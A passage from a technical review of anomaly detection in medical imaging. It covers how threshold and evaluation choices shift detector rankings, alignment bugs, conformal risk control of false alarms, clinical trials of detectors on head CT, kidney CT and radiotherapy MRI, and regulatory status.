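In the MIRTO study, choosing a threshold on the test data could raise or lower a method's score, depending on whether the validation threshold had been too strict or too lax. With a limit of 5 cm³ of false positives, REFLECT's validation threshold was too strict. It produced only 3.3 cm³ on the test patients, and matching the limit exactly would have raised its Dice score from 0.241 to 0.314. UCCD's threshold was slightly too lax. It produced 5.3 cm³, and matching the limit would have lowered its score from 0.441 to 0.433.

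The same effect may explain a result in the original UCCD paper. When Patrício and colleagues added their encoder to a masked diffusion model, its Dice score on multiple sclerosis rose from 0.050 to 0.095. Its AUPRC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, barely changed (0.095 before and 0.094 after). The encoder therefore had little effect on how well the model ranked lesion voxels above healthy ones, and the gain in Dice probably came from a better-placed threshold. The validation set used to choose that threshold had only ten patients.

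Comparing detectors at thresholds chosen on validation data is closer to what a clinic would experience. Comparing them at equal false-positive volume is better for judging the anomaly maps, although setting those thresholds requires the test labels.

### 15,552 ways to score the same maps

To test how much the rankings depend on the evaluation, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee listed choices that a careful researcher could defend. They used three ways of setting the threshold, four false-positive limits, three kinds of post-processing, three definitions of a lesion, four rules for when a lesion counts as found, three ways of combining patients, two choices of brain region to score, and six measures. Together, these give 15,552 possible pipelines.

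They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of detector and how much from the choices in the evaluation. The rest came from more complicated combinations of the two.

| Measure | Share due to the detector | Share due to evaluation choices |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by voxel | 95% | 5% |
| AUPRC, by voxel | 96% | 4% |
| Dice | 77% | 21% |
| Lesion sensitivity | 14% | 66% |

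REFLECT had the highest AUROC in all 2,592 pipelines. AUROC uses no threshold, limit or lesion definition, so these pipelines contain only six different calculations. This makes the result weaker evidence than 2,592 different calculations would be. The researchers acknowledge that the repetition inflates REFLECT's share.

The detector's large share for Dice is also misleading, since much of it comes from AnomalyDINO being far behind the others. Each of the three residual models ranked first in between 26% and 39% of the Dice pipelines. The false-positive limit made the most difference:

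| Limit (cm³) | REFLECT | UCCD | cDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.441 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 0.382 | 0.497 | 0.462 |
| 20 | 0.497 | 0.539 | 0.519 |
| 40 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.530 |

UCCD was clearly better than REFLECT when few false alarms were allowed. It still led by 0.12 when both produced exactly 5 cm³ of false alarms on the test patients, but at 40 cm³ the two performed equally well.

Their ranking also depended on how the researchers combined the patients' results. At 20 cm³, UCCD led REFLECT by 0.042 in average Dice per patient, but REFLECT led by 0.020 when Dice was computed over the pooled voxels of all patients. Pooling weights each patient in proportion to the flagged volume plus the true tumour volume, so large tumours have more influence on the score. Suppose detector A scores 0.8 on a patient with a combined volume of 180 cm³ and 0.2 on one with 20 cm³, while detector B scores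 0.6 on both. A's average per patient is 0.50 and its pooled score is 0.74, while B gets 0.60 either way. REFLECT resembles detector A because its best results come mostly from patients with large volumes.

Lesion sensitivity depended mostly on what counts as a lesion. The expert outlines contain 5,001 fragments smaller than 50 mm³, and no detector found any of them. REFLECT found 287 lesions, which is 61% of the 472 larger ones but only 5% of all 5,473 regions. Leaving out the fragments raises every detector's sensitivity by the same factor, so it cannot change their ranking. But sensitivities from different papers can't be compared unless each paper states what it counts as a lesion.

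### How deleting lesions can raise the Dice score

Many detectors delete doubtful clusters after thresholding. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee worked out when this improves the Dice score. Let a detector flag a volume p, of which T is lesion, when the true lesion volume is G. Then D = 2T/(p + G). Deleting a cluster of volume p′ that contains a lesion volume t′ changes the score to

2·(T − t′) / (p − p′ + G)

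This is higher than D whenever t′/p′ < D/2. With a Dice score of 0.54, deleting any cluster that is less than 27% lesion therefore raises the score, even if the cluster is the only sign of a small tumour. For example, if p = 100, G = 120 and T = 60 cm³, deleting a 4 cm³ cluster that contains 1 cm³ of lesion raises the score from 0.545 to 0.546.

The researchers applied a common clean-up procedure that keeps only clusters with a strongly abnormal core and then prunes them further. At equal false-positive volume, it raised UCCD's Dice score by 0.085. But the clean-up itself added almost nothing, and 0.078 of the gain came from the lower threshold that could be used once it had removed some false positives. The share of lesions that UCCD found fell from 67% to 63%, and REFLECT no longer found any small lesions.

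The way a detector combines its residuals also affects its accuracy. REFLECT's compressed grid has four channels, and the published version averages their residuals. Measuring how much the residuals vary across channels, and combining this with a smoothed image residual, raised the Dice score by 0.052 at equal false-positive volume without retraining. In a REFLECT model trained on other healthy scans, the gain was 0.038, but a different combination of the channels did best. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee therefore recommend changing how REFLECT combines its channels but do not claim that one formula is always best.

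Finally, changing the healthy training scans can reverse a ranking. When all four detectors trained on a larger collection that also included T1 scans, REFLECT's Dice score rose from 0.497 to 0.552 and UCCD's fell from 0.539 to 0.452. cDDPM's dropped to 0.216, but 72% of its new training scans were T1 and the test scans were T2, so this comparison mixes the effect of more varied data with that of the wrong contrast. In *Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities*, REFLECT's Dice score on strokes also changed with the source of the healthy scans.

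### Misaligned anomaly maps

The largest effect in the study came from a programming mistake. Each detector crops, rotates and resizes the scans in its own way, so a program has to reverse these steps before comparing the anomaly maps with the expert outlines. At first, the program read cDDPM's maps with their axes in the wrong order and ignored the crop. The average AUROC was 0.583, barely better than guessing. Correcting the alignment raised the AUROC for the same maps to 0.873 and the Dice score from about 0.02 to 0.54.

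The mistake was easy to overlook because 0.583 is a plausible score for a poor detector. The same kind of error in a set of REFLECT maps lowered the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.616. A third mistake, resizing REFLECT's maps without aligning them properly, gave a Dice score of 0.089 instead of 0.548.

Some files also contained the wrong voxel volume, so a limit labelled 20 cm³ actually allowed 17 cm³ for UCCD and 33 cm³ for cDDPM.

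Slice-level scores did little to reveal the alignment errors. A slice-level AUROC measures whether slices with a tumour score higher than slices without one, and moving voxels within a slice does not change which slices contain a tumour. REFLECT's misaligned maps still had a slice-level AUROC of 0.915. When the researchers deliberately flipped AnomalyDINO's maps from front to back, its slice-level AUROC rose by 0.18.

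Slice-level scores can also reflect brain size rather than lesions, because tumours mostly appear in the middle slices, where the brain is largest. A score based only on the area of brain in each slice reached an AUROC of 0.884. The three residual models reached 0.887 to 0.907, so nearly all of their apparent success could come from anatomy. Their slice scores did contain some information specific to each patient, because they worked considerably better than scores borrowed from other patients with brains of similar size.

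To catch alignment errors, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee send the expert outline through the same cropping and resizing as the scan, map it back, and compare it with the original. To pass, the two outlines must overlap well and have nearly the same centre. In addition, none of 56 combinations of swapped axes, flips and small shifts may fit clearly better. Correctly aligned maps passed in 1,342 of 1,344 cases.

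A second sign of misalignment, which can be checked without searching through alignments, is a patient AUROC below 0.5. This means the detector generally gives the tumour lower scores than healthy tissue. With the misaligned cDDPM maps, 24% of patients had an AUROC below 0.5, compared with only two of 312 with the correctly aligned REFLECT maps. In experiments with deliberate flips and swapped axes, the share of patients below 0.5 was enough to detect every error, even in samples of only 30 patients.

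### Limiting false alarms with conformal risk control

A limit on the average false-positive volume does not protect individual patients. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that instead limits the probability of a bad outcome in the next patient. Here, the target is at most a 10% probability of a false-positive volume above 20 cm³.

The method needs a calibration set, for which the researchers used the 24 validation patients. For each one, let t_i be the lowest threshold that keeps the false positives within 20 cm³. Patients with a high t_i are the difficult ones, whose healthy tissue scores high. If k of the n calibration patients exceed the limit at some threshold, the method accepts that threshold only if

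(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

The added 1 in the numerator stands for the new patient, who might also exceed the limit. With n = 24, the rule allows k = 1 but not k = 2, so the program sets the threshold at the second-highest t_i.

The guarantee follows from ranking the patients by difficulty. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, each of the 25 is equally likely to hold any rank. The new patient exceeds the limit only if they are one of the two most difficult, which has a probability of 2/25, or 8%.

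But this 8% is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might happen to draw. A hospital has only one. If its 24 patients are unusually easy, the threshold will be too low, and more than 10% of later patients will exceed the limit. This happens when at most one of the 24 belongs to the most difficult tenth of the population. The probability of that is

0.9²⁴ + 24 · 0.1 · 0.9²³ ≈ 0.08 + 0.21 = 0.29

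About three in ten calibration sets therefore miss the target. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee checked this by drawing 24 of the 312 test patients at random for calibration, 1,000 times. An average of about 8% of the remaining patients exceeded the limit, and 29% to 31% of the draws missed the target, depending on the detector. In the worst few per cent of draws, more than a fifth of the remaining patients exceeded the limit.

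A larger calibration set reduces how far the share of patients over the limit rises above 10%, but not how often it does so. With 100 patients, the rule allows nine to exceed the limit, which brings the average share close to 10%, and nearly half of the calibration draws then give a share slightly above 10%.

With the actual validation patients, all four detectors met the target on the test set, but at a considerable cost:

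| Detector | Patients above 20 cm³, ordinary threshold | Patients above 20 cm³, conformal threshold | Dice, ordinary threshold | Dice, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 15.7% | 7.4% | 0.497 | 0.444 |
| UCCD | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0.539 | 0.466 |
| cDDPM | 21.5% | 3.2% | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| AnomalyDINO | 27.2% | 3.8% | 0.166 | 0.083 |

cDDPM lost the most among the residual models because its threshold was much stricter than necessary. Only 3.2% of patients exceeded the limit, when 10% would have been acceptable. This is the opposite kind of bad luck, a calibration set that happened to be difficult for that detector.

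A stricter method, risk-controlling prediction sets, is designed to meet the target in at least 90% of calibration sets. With 24 patients, it can't allow any to exceed the limit, so the most difficult patient determines the threshold for everyone. The Dice score fell to 0.302 for UCCD, 0.254 for cDDPM and 0.040 for REFLECT, which flagged almost nothing at that threshold. A hospital that wanted this stronger guarantee would need many more calibration patients to keep the detector useful.

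Someone also has to outline the lesions in the calibration scans, because otherwise the program cannot separate false positives from true ones. The researchers tried a version that needs no outlines and instead limits the total flagged volume to 20 cm³. UCCD's Dice score fell to 0.098, which is expected because most of the tumours are several times larger than the limit.

Both methods also assume that new patients resemble the calibration patients. PatchCore's results on healthy volunteers in the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues suggest that a new scanner can break this assumption. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and the hospital would have to recalibrate the detector on scans from the new machine.

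## Use in clinical work: head CT triage, kidney CT and radiotherapy checks

The number of false alarms a hospital can accept depends on what its staff do with flagged scans. A false alarm that only moves a scan up the reading list makes other patients wait slightly longer, but one that a doctor mistakes for a tumour can lead to further tests. Three studies tested detectors for specific hospital tasks, and only the one on kidney tumours used a diffusion model.

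| | Head CT triage (2022) | Kidney CT (2026) | MRI check before radiotherapy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | GAN | Latent diffusion | Tokenised autoencoder |
| Purpose | Move emergencies up the reading list | Mark possible tumours | Hold back unusual scans before automated planning |
| Who would act | The radiologist working through the list | The radiologist reading the scan | Radiotherapy staff |
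| Cost of a false alarm | Other patients wait longer | Time, and perhaps further tests | An unnecessary check |
| Cost of a miss | An emergency waits longer | A tumour may go unnoticed | An error may reach the treatment plan |

In head CT triage, a radiologist still reads every scan, so the detector affects only the reading order. In an automated radiotherapy workflow, an unflagged scan could go straight to the planning software, so a miss is potentially more serious.

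### Head CT triage with a GAN

Emergency departments use head CT to look for bleeding, strokes and other urgent conditions. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), the same type of model as f-AnoGAN, on normal head CT scans from 34,085 people. For each slice of a new scan, the program finds the closest normal image, measures the difference in density, and compares it with the usual difference at that height in the head. The sum over all slices is the scan's anomaly score.

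The main test covered 1,795 consecutive emergency patients at a second hospital. An emergency radiologist with 14 years' experience sorted the scans into five categories, and the two most serious counted as emergencies. There were 197 of these, or 11%. Lee and colleagues had fixed their thresholds beforehand on scans from the first hospital:

| Aim of the threshold at the first hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed (of 197) | False alarms (of 1,598) |
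|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance | 0.78 | 0.81 | 44 | 305 |
| 95% sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.63 | about 22 | about 590 |
| 100% sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.47 | about 8 | about 850 |

The threshold that caught every emergency at the first hospital missed 4% of emergencies at the second and flagged more than half of the other patients. Detection was best for conditions that needed immediate treatment (AUROC 0.95). The AUROC was 0.86 for bleeding inside the skull, the most common emergency.

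Lee and colleagues then simulated the effect on a radiology department, using the best-balance threshold. Two radiologists each read all 1,795 scans in blocks of 23 or 24, once with the detector and once without, at least two weeks apart. With the detector, flagged scans moved to the front of the block and appeared in red, and the readers could overlay a map of the suspected lesion.

| Median wait before a reader opened the scan | Without detector | With detector |
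|---|---|---|
| All emergencies | 423 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Emergencies the detector missed | 358 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Non-emergencies | 327 seconds | 365 seconds |

An average block contained about two correctly flagged emergencies and four false alarms, and roughly every second block contained a missed emergency. The detector therefore helped most emergency patients, but the 44 it missed had to wait behind the false alarms.

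Each scan took about 30 seconds and a whole block took less than 12 minutes, which limits how much time the detector could save or add. Real queues vary in length, and other work interrupts radiologists. Lee and colleagues also expected false alarms from old, treated strokes and harmless cysts, because the detector had no access to earlier scans or clinical notes.

The accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest. Mahé and colleagues reviewed 33 brain-imaging studies, of which four used GANs and 11 used diffusion models. No one appears to have published a similar simulation with a diffusion-based detector.

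### Kidney CT with latent diffusion

Doctors often discover kidney tumours on CT scans ordered for other reasons. In *Kidney Cancer Detection Using 3D-Based Latent Diffusion Models*, Dusseljee, de Boer and Hering (2026) tested whether a diffusion model could find these tumours. Their program locates each kidney, cuts out a 96×96×128 mm block around it and compresses the block. It then adds noise up to level 500, denoises the result towards a healthy kidney, and subtracts this reconstruction from the scan.

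The training scans came from 6,800 patients at a Dutch hospital. The scans had no lesion outlines, so the researchers counted a kidney as healthy if the radiology report called it normal or did not mention it. The diffusion model learned only from healthy kidneys. A separate classifier, trained to tell healthy kidneys from diseased ones, steered the denoising towards healthy tissue, so the method does use some information about disease.

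The table gives the results on 30 scans from the same hospital, with 98 outlined lesions in total. A lesion counted as found if a mark overlapped it by at least 20%, with overlap measured as in the MIRTO study. The percentages are averages per scan.

| Detector | Lesions found | Marks that were lesions | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random denoising | 15% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Diffusion, deterministic denoising | 3% | 2% | 0.08 |
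| nnDetection (supervised) | 73% | 51% | not applicable |
| nnU-Net (supervised) | 67% | 78% | 0.68 |

Both diffusion versions missed most of the lesions, and nearly all their marks were false alarms. Results on a second test set were similar. Neither this paper nor the thesis behind it reports specificity per patient, so it is unclear how many people with healthy kidneys the detector would flag.

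*Latent Diffusion Models for Weakly Supervised Kidney Anomaly Detection* (Dusseljee, 2025), a thesis, examines why the reconstructions failed. The version with random denoising suffered mainly from content drift, meaning that it redrew healthy anatomy, especially at the kidney's edge, in the medulla (its inner part) and where the blood vessels enter. These areas look different in every patient, and their brightness also depends on how long after contrast injection the scan was taken. The redrawn anatomy often left larger residuals than the lesions did.

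The deterministic version was more prone to lesion copying. Its denoising steps exactly reverse its noising steps, so without guidance it would return roughly the original scan, including the lesion. It depended on the classifier to remove lesions, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.55 on kidneys without added noise, so noise was not the cause. Dusseljee suspects that healthy and diseased tissue are harder to tell apart after compression. Errors in the labels taken from the reports may also have contributed.

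Some lesions would be hard to find even with a perfect reconstruction. Cysts and tumours that take up little contrast agent can be about as bright as the surrounding tissue, so there is little difference between the scan and its reconstruction. The grey disks that Meissen and colleagues drew into brain scans were hard to detect for the same reason.

Both diffusion versions missed every lesion over 7 cm, whereas large lesions were the easiest to find in most brain studies. The supervised nnDetection found 72% of them. Many of these tumours did not fit inside the block around the kidney. In one example, the model generated an entirely new kidney and the detector still missed the tumour. Both diffusion versions did find a 0.8 cm lesion that nnDetection missed, but this was a single case.

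Another diffusion detector scored much higher on liver tumours. *Anatomically constrained liver CT anomaly detection using healthy priors with diffusion-based inpainting* reports an average Dice score of 0.596 and an AUROC of 0.861. However, all 1,000 test slices contained an abnormality, and only pixels inside the liver counted. The test therefore did not measure false alarms in healthy patients, and the scores are not comparable with those for whole kidney scans.

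### MRI checks before radiotherapy

Planning software calculates radiation dose from tissue density, which CT measures and MRI does not. Some hospitals scan prostate cancer patients only with MRI and use software to generate a synthetic CT image from the scan. This software can fail on unusual scans. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* shows a case in which the software left out bone and added soft tissue that wasn't there because the patient had a metal hip implant. The software is not intended for patients with implants, but an automated workflow could process such a scan anyway. The paper proposes a detector that would flag the scan for a person to check.

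The detector was trained on scans of 384 prostate cancer patients from one scanner, so "normal" here means similar to those scans rather than healthy. An anomaly is anything that makes a scan differ from them, such as an implant, patient movement or the wrong scanner settings.

The model is a VQ-VAE-type autoencoder, which represents each slice as a grid of codebook entries, or tokens. A second network learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones. If it gives the actual token probability p, the token's surprise is −log p, which is 0.7 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The detector also replaces hidden tokens with predicted ones and uses LPIPS to measure how much the image changes. A slice's anomaly score is the number of pixels that these two measures flag.

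| Test | Anomalies | Reference standard | AUROC | Sensitivity at 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, simulated faults | 242 | Faults added to normal scans | 0.97 | 91.0% |
| Pelvis, real anomalies | 36 | Known implants, cropped images and other faults | 0.95 | 90.9% |
| Brain | 255 | One radiologist's annotations | 0.81 | not given |

The sensitivities are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the test results instead of fixing it beforehand. The specificity is also uncertain because there were only about 50 normal pelvic scans. A false-alarm rate of 5% means two or three of those scans, and the true rate could plausibly be between just under 1% and about 14%.

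The detector missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors inject to move the rectum away from the radiation. The paper suggests that the gel may resemble normal variation in this region. These five misses do not fit the reported sensitivity of 90.9%, because missing five of the 36 real anomalies at that threshold would mean a sensitivity of at most 86%.

Of the 36 real anomalies, 22 were in scans with different acquisition settings from the training scans, including all the cropped images and half of the hip implants. The detector may have responded to the settings instead of the implant. Detecting unusual settings could still be useful for quality control, but it weakens the evidence that the detector recognises implants. In the brain test, the researchers used the annotations to pick the slice where each abnormality was largest, an advantage the detector would not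 have in practice.

The study did not test whether scans with high anomaly scores lead to planning errors, or whether unflagged scans are safe to use. It is therefore unknown whether the detector would prevent harm.

### How prevalence changes the value of an alarm

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common disease is among the people scanned, as well as on the detector. If p is the prevalence, the share is

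sensitivity·p / (sensitivity·p + (1 − specificity)·(1 − p))

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 processes scans from 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease. It finds 45 of the 50 diseased patients and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 19% of its alarms are correct. If 30% of the patients have the disease, the same detector raises 270 true alarms and 140 false ones, and 66% are correct. The specificity would have to rise to about 0.95 for half of the alarms to be correct at 5% prevalence.

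A mammography study provides the figures needed for this calculation with a diffusion model. *MammoDiff* (Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, again guided by a classifier, to turn each mammogram into a healthy-looking one, and scored each image by its average residual. On 304 mammograms from one cancer centre in Jordan, about half of them with malignant disease, sensitivity was 0.60 and specificity was 0.74.

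The table gives the results per 1,000 scans. The prevalences in the radiotherapy row and the last row are assumptions.

| Detector | Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 45 | 190 | 5 | 19% |
| Worked example | 30% | 270 | 140 | 30 | 66% |
| Head CT triage, second hospital | 11% | 85 | 170 | 25 | 33% |
| Radiotherapy check | 2% | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
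| MammoDiff, test set | 50% | 303 | 128 | 201 | 70% |
| MammoDiff, screening | 1% | 6 | 256 | 4 | 2% |

On the test set, 70% of MammoDiff's alarms were correct. In a screening programme where 1% of mammograms show cancer, about 2% of its alarms would be correct, and it would still miss four cancers in ten. These estimates may be too favourable because they assume the same sensitivity as on the test set, and cancers found in screening tend to be smaller.

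Nasayreh and colleagues say that MammoDiff is not ready for clinical use. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels did better, with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.85, so they see no advantage in the diffusion model for a hospital that only wants to classify images. MammoDiff's one extra benefit is a map of the suspicious areas, which they did not check against lesion outlines.

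The acceptable share of false alarms depends on the setting. In head CT triage, two out of three alarms were false, but the radiologists spent only a few extra seconds on each one. In breast screening, a false alarm can mean calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

### Effects on clinicians and patients

There appears to be no published prospective trial of a diffusion-based anomaly detector, and no study comparing clinicians' diagnoses with and without the detector's anomaly maps. Unpublished or ongoing trials may exist. The 16 radiologists in the study by Bercea and colleagues rated reconstructed images but did not use anomaly maps to make diagnoses.

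Reviews of the field also report limited validation. In *A Systematic Review of Diffusion Models for Medical Image-Based Diagnosis*, Azad, Fahad and colleagues (2026) examined 68 studies published up to 2024, covering anomaly detection and seven other tasks. Clinicians took part in some way in 57% of the studies, but only 10% had a real-time implementation, and they found little validation in real clinical settings. Mahé and colleagues list limited external validation among the main barriers to clinical use in brain imaging.

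The head CT simulation comes closest to a reader study, although it used a GAN. It measured how quickly the radiologists worked but did not report whether the detector affected their diagnostic accuracy. The radiologists also had the new order, the red labels and the lesion maps together, so the effect of the maps alone is unknown.

Radiologists may look less carefully at scans the detector has not flagged. In the simulation, the median reading time for non-emergencies fell from 31 to 28 seconds. Lee and colleagues think the readers may have become more confident about scans that the detector classed as normal. The reading time stayed at about 29 seconds for the 44 emergencies the detector missed, so there was no sign that the readers rushed them, though this does not prove that they noticed the emergencies.

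### Regulatory status

No diffusion-based anomaly detector appears to have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though public descriptions of cleared products sometimes omit the type of model. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 FDA authorisations of medical AI in the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 84 went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other two created new device categories. One of them, for Parkinson-like syndromes, uses diffusion MRI, a scan that measures the movement of water and is unrelated to diffusion models.

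Recent chest X-ray products are also of a different kind. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA granted 510(k) clearance in September to software that detects lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other chest abnormalities. The software builds on a foundation model, a large network trained for general use and then adapted to a task. In June, the FDA gave a Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). This designation can speed up a review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

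The usual regulatory route may be harder for a detector for unknown diseases. Its maker would need a comparable product already on the market or have to apply for a new category. The maker would also have to decide which diseases to test, since no study can include every abnormality the detector is supposed to find.
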